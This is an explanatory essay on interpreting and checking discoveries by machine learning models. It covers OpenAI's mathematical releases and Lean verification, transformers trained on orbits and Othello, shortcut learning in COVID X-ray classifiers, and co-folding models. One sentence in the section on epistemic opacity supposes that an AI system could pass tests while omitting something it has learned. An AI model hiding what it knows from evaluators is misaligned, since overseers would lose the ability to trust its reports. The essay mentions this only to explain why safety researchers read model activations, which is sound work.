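# Interpreting and verifying knowledge that machine learning models discover

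## What does it mean for a trained model to have discovered something?

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, called a model, can capture regularities that no person has stated. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, although no biologist can write down a rule for doing so. Some weather models, trained on decades of past records, forecast the next ten days even though nobody programmed the equations of air flow into them. Interpretability is the attempt to work out how such a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers do this partly to study the model itself, for instance to find its faults, and partly to learn about the world. If the model has captured something true about proteins or storms, a person might be able to extract it, state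 it and test it.

### Networks, parameters and held-out data

Most of these models are neural networks, which are chains of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, the layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W a table of weights, b a list of offsets and f the fixed function. The entries of W and b are the network's parameters (many writers call all of them weights). A layer that turns 100 numbers into 50 has 100 × 50 + 50 = 5,050 parameters. Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast has about 37 million, and large language models, which are networks trained on text, have many billions.

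Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program repeatedly compares the network's output on some examples with the right answers and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the list h at each layer, called an activation, varies with the input. A representation is the way information about the input is laid out across these activations. For example, a network that sorts photographs may record whether a dog is present in a single number, or it may spread that information over several hundred numbers, none of which means anything alone.

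A network with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them proves little. Researchers therefore set aside part of the data before training and test the finished model on it. A low error on this held-out data shows that the model has learned a regularity that extends beyond the examples it was fitted to, but not how far it extends. If the held-out patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, the score doesn't directly measure how well the model would work at a second hospital with different scanners and patients. Such a difference between the training data and the data met in use is usually called distribution shift.

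### Discoveries that anyone can check without the model

Some machine discoveries are objects that a person can check without knowing anything about the model that produced them. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, paired a language model with an evaluator. The language model wrote variants of a short program, the evaluator ran each variant and scored its output, and the best programs went back to the language model as material for the next round. One target was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest possible set of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until a program from FunSearch built one with 512. A person can check the new set by taking each of its 130,816 pairs of points, computing the single point that would complete a line with them, and confirming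 that this point is not in the set. This check proves that 512 points are possible but not that 512 is the maximum.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 successor, applied a similar loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Anyone can confirm the result by expanding the algebra.

A mathematical proof belongs in the same group if every step is explicit enough for a machine to follow. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in that form, and a small program verifies each step. Authors can mark an unfilled gap with the keyword "sorry", so a finished proof contains none. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-open problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the formal proofs of all ten contained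 no "sorry".

The company's next large release was less complete. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 such manuscripts, which is 22% of 722 but 44% of 372, so the 42% is probably a share of problems rather than manuscripts. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave about 42%.

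The most striking result, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zero with real part above 7/8, has been formally checked. Most of the results have not been formalised, so readers have only the written arguments. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction on which two others depended. Errors can spread because the manuscripts depend on one another. The claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers (whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions) uses two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues list both as unconfirmed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT cited by Infobae, expects most of the proofs to turn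 out correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A successful Lean check shows only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the collection. This is a small job for the zeta result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

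A valid Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the written paper's argument for it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

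Bastounis and colleagues found related mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They take no position on whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. So there is good reason to believe the theorem, but referees still need to check the written argument, as they would any other.

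All of this assumes that the object is public. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence half of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until outsiders can read the proof or run a formal version of it, they have to rely on the company's claim.

### Discoveries that stay in the parameters

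AlphaFold produces nothing comparable that a checker could verify. Each of its predictions is a set of atomic coordinates, which a laboratory can test by determining the protein's structure, and AlphaFold did very well in blind trials of this kind. But whatever general regularity lets the network predict the shapes of proteins outside its training data from their sequences exists only as the joint effect of its parameters. The same holds for a weather model. A meteorologist can compare tomorrow's forecast with tomorrow's weather, but this doesn't provide a general statement about the atmosphere that could be true or false by itself.

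The distinction concerns the product, so one system can fall on both sides of it. OpenAI's mathematical model produced manuscripts that people can check. Its ability to pick a promising approach stayed in its parameters, and the ten abridged reasoning summaries that OpenAI published reveal that ability only partially.

The two cases also differ in how much past failures matter. OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, but a correct proof of one theorem is correct no matter how many other attempts failed. Sutherland still wants the failures published, and anyone judging the model's ability needs them. When the discovery is the trained model itself, its record of successes and failures is a large part of the evidence, so reporting only selected successes would be misleading.

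### Three claims

"The model has discovered how planets move" can mean at least three things:

1. The model predicts well.
2. It does so by mechanism M.
3. The world works by M.

The prediction claim requires low error on held-out data, preferably gathered under the conditions in which people will use the model. The mechanism claim is about the computation inside the model, so it requires evidence from inside the model. The most important evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change an internal quantity and check whether the output changes as M implies. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes. The world claim requires new observations or experiments whose outcome does not depend on the model.

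Planetary astronomy shows that we can know how a model makes good predictions even when it describes the world wrongly. Ptolemy's tables, from the second century, computed each planet's position from circles that ride on other circles. They predicted fairly well for their time, and anyone could read the procedure and confirm that it used these circles, but planets do not move that way.

Johannes Kepler worked with Tycho Brahe's observations, which were far more precise than earlier ones. Aryal (2026) recounts in *Studying proof data with proof theory* that Kepler measured from the Sun's true position, whereas earlier astronomers had used an imaginary Sun moving at constant speed. He found that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and he settled on an ellipse for the orbit of Mars. His changes cut the error in the predicted position of Mars from over four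 degrees to a small fraction of one. Yet he wrongly believed that a force like magnetism, turning with the Sun, swept the planets around.

Isaac Newton derived a force from the shape of the orbit. With the Sun at the origin, the ellipse is r = p/(1 + e cos θ), where r is the planet's distance from the Sun, θ is its angle, and p and e fix the size and shape of the orbit. The planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so h = r² · dθ/dt is constant, which means the acceleration points along the line to the Sun. In modern notation, with u = 1/r, the size of that acceleration is h²u²(u″ + u), where u″ is the second derivative of u with respect to θ. For the ellipse, u = (1 + e cos θ)/p and u″ = −(e cos θ)/p, so the cosine terms cancel and the acceleration is h²/(p r²), which is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

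So far this only restates Kepler's description in other terms. Evidence from elsewhere made it a claim about the world. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so if the Earth's pull also weakens with the square of distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3,600 of the rate of a falling stone, and it very nearly does. Aryal points out that rival systems fitted the observations about equally well at the time, and that the link to motion on Earth gave a reason to prefer Kepler's. Newton's law does not fully account for the orbit of Mercury, which rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts. General relativity later explained the difference.

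Nobody in that history had to argue for the mechanism claim, because Ptolemy, Kepler and Newton had written down their calculations. Suppose instead that Kepler had fitted a neural network to Brahe's observations and that it predicted the position of Mars to within a fraction of a degree. The network might compute something equivalent to an ellipse, or it might add up a long series of circles, which can imitate the same orbit as closely as one likes. Testing it on held-out positions of Mars would not reveal which. One would have to find an internal quantity that seems to represent the distance to the Sun and change it. If the network uses the area rule, halving that distance should quadruple the angular speed it predicts. A positive result would be a finding about the network, and someone would still have to check whether planets behave that way.

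### Epistemic opacity, and who wants the knowledge out

The owner of a trained network can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication, but the network can still be what the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in the 2000s, called epistemically opaque. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque if the person, given what human beings are like, could not know them. A simulation of colliding galaxies has too many steps for anyone to follow, though its programmers at least chose the equations. A trained network also has too many steps to follow, and nobody chose its rule. Because the definition refers to a person and a time, ordinary opacity can shrink as methods improve. We can only find out whether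 networks are essentially opaque by trying to understand them.

Opacity also affects checkable outputs, though less severely. Lean can certify a proof that no mathematician understands. Aryal compared 96 formal projects from OpenAI's release with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, and found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. This is a single-author preprint, and proof size is a crude proxy for clarity. Still, readers usually look for the idea of a proof in its intermediate claims, and many of OpenAI's don't make the proof any smaller.

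How much a model's opacity matters depends on what someone wants from the model. Scientists mostly want theories, because a theory can apply to cases outside the data and connect to other theories, as Newton's connected the orbit of Mars to the fall of a stone. Clinicians need to judge the patient in front of them, who may differ from those in the training data. A doctor can weigh a reason ("the model responds to this shadow on the lung") against the rest of the case, but would find a bare probability hard to challenge. Safety researchers want to find out what a system has learned, including information that its answers omit or contradict. Good test answers are not enough, because a system could give the same ones while omitting something it has learned, which is why much of the work on tools for reading activations comes from people concerned with safety.

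## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the real structure?

Accurate prediction shows that a model follows some rule that works on data like the test data, but other rules may work equally well. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example with two laws of attraction towards a central point. Under one law the pull weakens with the square of the distance, as in Newton's gravity, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance, as with a spring. In units where both laws give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1, a body that starts at distance 1 and moves sideways at speed 1 travels round the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even a perfect and endless recording of this orbit can't show which law produced it.

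Starting the body at a different distance can distinguish the inverse-square law from the spring law, but more recordings of the same orbit can't. On a circle with four times the radius, the body takes eight times as long to go round under the inverse-square law and the same time under the spring law.

### Why many models fit the same data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. His example was predicting an outcome from a weighted sum of five variables chosen from 30. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas come within 1% of the lowest error. A reader would draw a different conclusion from each formula about which variables matter.

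A model can predict accurately without finding the real structure, often because inputs vary together. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and x₂ equals x₁ in every example. Then the formula w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ predicts y exactly for every value of w, including w = 0, which leaves x₁ out. Held-out examples from the same source don't reveal the problem, because x₂ equals x₁ there too. The formulas give different predictions only on examples where x₁ and x₂ differ, and someone may have to create these by changing x₂ on purpose.

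Neural networks have many more parameters than this formula, so they have more ways to fit the data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equal held-out accuracy. They retrained image classifiers several times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed on altered ones, such as blurred photographs.

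When several rules fit the data, a training procedure produces one of them. Its tendency to produce some rules rather than others is called its inductive bias.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits and tested whether its inductive bias favoured Newton's mechanics. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people then adapt to many tasks. Theirs was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer computes each prediction from all the earlier inputs.

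Each simulated solar system had one star and up to ten planets. The planets obeyed Newton's laws, except that the simulation left out their small pull on each other. A program recorded every body's x and y coordinates either weekly or every six months. It then divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins and replaced each coordinate with the label of its bin, called a token. The transformer, which had 109 million parameters, learned to predict the next token by training on 10 million sequences containing 20 billion tokens in total.

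The transformer predicted positions in held-out solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that the predictions account for all the variation in the true values. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force by training it further on examples of the new task. Newton's law gives the force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had been using this law to predict positions should need few examples to predict forces. But when the researchers gave the transformer 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

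They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and the size of the force only. This time they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits given numbers, to the transformer's predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
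| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

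The oracle shows that the data and the formula search were good enough to find the law. It doesn't show how a transformer that computed forces internally would behave after fine-tuning, because the oracle received the relevant quantities directly and had no earlier training for fine-tuning to disturb. According to the paper's appendix, each galaxy was a fresh random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so getting five unrelated formulas suggests that no short formula fits the predictions well, not necessarily that the network contains five laws.

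When the researchers simplified the task by training another transformer only on pairs of bodies with similar masses, symbolic regression still gave an incorrect force law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r). They also gave three large language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were also poor.

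### Inductive bias probes

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures how the network extrapolates after fine-tuning and doesn't use its activations. In most interpretability research, by contrast, a probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations.

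The researcher has to begin with a candidate world model, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). For an orbit, the state comprises the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Make a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, for example by giving each state the label 0 or 1 at random.
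2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset.
3. Record the copy's outputs on held-out inputs.
4. Repeat with many random datasets and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

Two measures summarise the comparison. The inductive bias towards respecting state, R-IB, is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same output. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, D-IB, is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same output. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's output for x, then

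R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Suppose there are four held-out inputs, where a and b are in state 1 and c and d are in state 2. There are four ways to label the two states. Network P extrapolates by state, but network Q wrongly treats b as being in state 2.

| Labels of states 1 and 2 | P's outputs for a, b, c, d | Q's outputs for a, b, c, d |
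|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

For P, the outputs for a and b agree in every row, as do those for c and d, so R-IB is 1. The outputs for each pair from different states (a–c, a–d, b–c and b–d) agree in half of the rows, so D-IB is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A perfect network can't get a higher D-IB here, because random labelling gives both states the same label half of the time.

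For Q, a and b agree in half the rows and c and d in all of them, so R-IB is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. The pairs a–c and a–d agree half the time and b–c and b–d always agree, so the average agreement is 3/4 and D-IB is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. A network that gave the same output for everything would have a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the test needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

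The test on orbits used 100 datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, and measured how close the transformer's outputs were instead of whether they were equal. The transformer often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Othello is a common test of whether a network has learned a world model. Two players take turns placing tiles on an eight-by-eight board, and which moves are legal depends on the tiles already there. The network receives only the list of moves. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million games. They also trained each type on a simpler problem, a walk along a line of up to five positions, where each token means left, right or stay. One type was a transformer. The other four were recurrent networks, which read one token at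 a time and carry forward only a summary of earlier tokens.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

These scores are for a line of five positions; the networks did better with fewer positions. Before fine-tuning, every network's most likely next token was legal 100% of the time on the line and over 99% of the time in Othello. The score on the line is weaker evidence, because a network could get 100% by always choosing "stay", which is legal everywhere, while Othello has no such move. Yet a transformer that started the Othello test from random parameters scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to make legal moves had not brought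 the transformer's extrapolations any closer to the board.

The networks seemed to group boards by their legal next moves. When two different boards allowed the same moves, the fine-tuned networks were more likely to give them the same output. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs, compared with 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. When a network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board got some tiles wrong, the reconstructed board still often allowed exactly the right moves. This makes sense because, before fine-tuning, the networks were trained only to predict the next move.

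However, a recurrent network can't play legally throughout a game if its summary of the game contains only the current legal moves. Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, and the network can't access earlier moves again. Mamba's moves were legal 99.9% of the time, so it must carry forward more about the board than the legal next moves, even though its D-IB also fell to 0.485 for boards with the same legal next moves. The probe measures which distinctions a network uses when it extrapolates from a few examples, and a network can have information about the board that it doesn't use in this way.

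Other results in the same paper support this reading. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to judge whether black or white had more tiles, which depends only on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters, so the earlier training had clearly taught it something useful about the board.

### Ellipses or forces

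Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. In the transformer that Vafa's team had released, the direction in these lists that best tracked the true coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit projected this way became four blurred clouds of points. A network can't easily compute a force that depends on distance without an accurate representation of position.

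The network may have had a better map than an R² of 0.86 suggests, because it predicted positions almost perfectly and a linear fit can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be nonlinear but show that a good linear one is possible. In experiments with simple waves, the map's error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.5. At larger scales, extra data helped less, but reducing the bins from 7,000 to 128 still helped a lot.

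They made three changes to the training:

- **Smoothness.** The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.
- **Noisy contexts.** Small errors now built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors.
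- **Short context.** They restricted the number of past positions that the network received, called the context length, to two.

The first two changes gave accurate predictions, but the network still didn't represent forces precisely. It needed the short context for that. To see why, suppose that r₁ and r₂ are a planet's last two positions, written as vectors from the sun, and Δt is a short time step. The next position is approximately

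r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ − GM·r₂/|r₂|³ · Δt²

where M is the sun's mass. The part 2r₂ − r₁ continues the motion in a straight line, and the remaining term is the effect of gravity. The formula uses no earlier positions. A network that receives only two positions and follows this rule has to compute the gravitational term.

With a long context, the network can fit an ellipse instead. In x and y coordinates, the earlier equation of the ellipse becomes |r| + e₁x + e₂y = p. Each past position gives one linear equation for the three unknowns e₁, e₂ and p, so three exact positions are enough, and more help to average out noise. The two-position rule amplifies noise. If each position has an independent random error, the typical error in 2r₂ − r₁ is √5 times as large as the error in a single position.

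The activations were consistent with this account. With a context of two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian. The Keplerian network had the lower prediction error.

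This problem was easier than the original because the sun's mass never varied, so the strength of the pull depended only on distance. Vafa and colleagues' transformer would have had to infer the masses as well. A probe can show that activations contain the force, but not that the network uses it to predict the next position. Most importantly, the researchers knew from Newton's law that two positions were enough. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know which restriction to impose, and choosing the network with the best held-out predictions would have led them to the ellipses.

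### Can fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to testing a network by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning changes its parameters. A poor result might mean either that the network never learned the law or that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbital experiment but kept the network's parameters fixed and trained only a linear probe on its activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern, with a correlation above 0.90 on solar systems unlike those in training. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05.

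They found that the deeper layers had changed most. Fine-tuning had replaced quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, with ones that stay constant, such as mass. This fits the formulas that Vafa and colleagues obtained, three of which contain only a mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. They found that fine-tuned versions could still appear to recover the gas's internal energy accurately, because they had learned it during fine-tuning.

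Their positive result on orbits is less decisive than their criticism of the method. An ordinary correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an R² of 0.81, and Liu and colleagues regarded 0.9 as only a partial representation of the force. The result suggests that the original transformer had some information about forces, but does not show that it computed forces to predict orbits.

So transformers can learn Newton's mechanics, contrary to the broad reading of the orbital experiment. Bad force predictions after fine-tuning also don't show that the network had no information about forces beforehand. But the central claim, that near-perfect prediction doesn't show that a network has found the law, is now better supported, because the network that represented ellipses predicted better than the one that represented forces. And whatever caused the bad force predictions, a physicist who fine-tuned the original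 transformer on a few known forces would have got wrong answers for the others.

Researchers face the same difficulty with models that generate video. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that networks trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws to varying degrees, and warns that a video that violates a physical law doesn't prove that the network hasn't learned it.

### X-ray classifiers that recognised the source of the image

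Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks and found that they relied largely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the available data but have nothing to do with the disease (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

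The training data made this likely. The negative examples were 112,120 images from a single American hospital, taken before the pandemic. The positive examples were 408 images that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, just as x₂ did in the formula above. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, describes this as worst-case confounding, because a network can succeed just by recognising which dataset an image comes from.

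The networks did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. To check other explanations, DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and, separately, counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The same problem appeared in both tests.

They then used saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive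 image by about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, nearly all had a smaller effect. Since swapping the letters left the lungs unchanged, the result is strong evidence that the network relied on the letters, at least for these two images.

The networks did use some evidence of the disease. When another network learned to make negative images look positive, it changed the letters and borders, but it also added cloudiness to the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19.

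Even a test at a second hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. A network can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if men make up more of the positive cases at both hospitals, it can use sex to improve its score at both without finding any sign of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

### Binding sites that no longer bind

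Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape together with the position of the small molecule, called the ligand. AlphaFold 3, the best known of them, placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position on a standard benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether such models respond correctly when the chemistry that holds a ligand in place is removed.

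The researchers started with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged parts of the enzyme's pocket help hold it. The researchers made three altered versions of the pocket by replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. The second used phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky rings. The third used amino acids as unlike the originals as possible.

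AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all kept ATP in nearly the same place after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, some models shifted it, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the blocked pocket. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the models might have memorised it. But three of the four did much the same with MEK1, a protein whose structure was not in the training data. The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. More than half of the ligands that it had originally placed correctly stayed in place after each kind of change. Its confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among predictions with confidence above 80, between 42% and 52% still had the original ligand position, compared with 78% for the unaltered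 proteins.

A ligand that stays in place isn't always a mistake, so Masters and colleagues used physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would remain bound to each version of CDK2. The estimate was 61% for the unaltered protein and zero for the blocked and reversed pockets. With glycine it was 42%, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, and the results for the other two changes are much stronger evidence.

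The researchers also changed the ligand by replacing ATP's negative phosphate groups with positive ones, which the pocket should repel. The simulations no longer produced the original binding position. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the ligand once its charge reached +3, but the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

In a separate test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which weakens its binding to a different enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after a single methyl group. They describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably reacted too early. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose gradually. The models evidently respond to some chemical changes, though not reliably in the way physics requires.

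The models' inputs probably explain this. Besides the protein's sequence, most of the models use similar sequences from other species and known structures of related proteins. Changing 11 amino acids out of several hundred hardly affects which relatives a search finds, so much of the input stays the same and still indicates the old pocket. Relying on relatives works well for natural proteins, because related ones usually bind similar molecules in similar places, but it fails when protein engineers redesign the pocket, as they often do.

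Nobody determined the structures of these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence depends on the simulations and on basic chemistry. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) extends the approach from binding sites to whole proteins. It made deliberately disruptive changes to 5% to 70% of the amino acids in 200 sequences, and found that the predicted shapes can stay the same even when they would be expected to change on physical grounds.

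## If the outputs can be tested, why look inside the model?

A network can predict orbits almost perfectly without using Newton's law, but someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next month may not care. People rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors recommended aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to recommend it, because patients who took it usually felt better. By the same reasoning, a scientist could trust a model that has passed enough tests without examining its parameters.

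### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. They wrote about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a belief is justified if a person holds it because of the results of a reliable simulation, even if no one has followed its steps.

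Goldman didn't require the believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek do, since otherwise the theory couldn't explain why scientists put so much work into testing simulations. They list four sources of such reasons:

1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
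2. **Robustness.** Models built in different ways may agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole regional populations, closely agreed on when it would peak, though one infected 5% to 10% more of the population.
3. **Track record.** Modelling techniques have a history of successes and failures.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this fairly weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

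Each source needs its own support, and they admit that they can't say where this chain ends. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, suggests that demanding full transparency from AI may be unreasonable, because conclusions drawn from observations can always be wrong, even when people reach them unaided.

Durán and Formanek think much of their argument extends beyond simulations, but some of its support is weaker for a trained network. There is little to verify, because nobody wrote down the equations the network should solve. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same data, since they may share the same mistakes. So the case for trusting a network rests mostly on validation and the network's track record.

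### Models that only suggest hypotheses

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a network sometimes doesn't even need to be reliable. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how someone arrives at a hypothesis and what justifies it. If a network only helps someone arrive at a hypothesis, its opacity does no harm. For example, a network's success at predicting one property of knots from others encouraged mathematicians to look for a connection, which they then proved with a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

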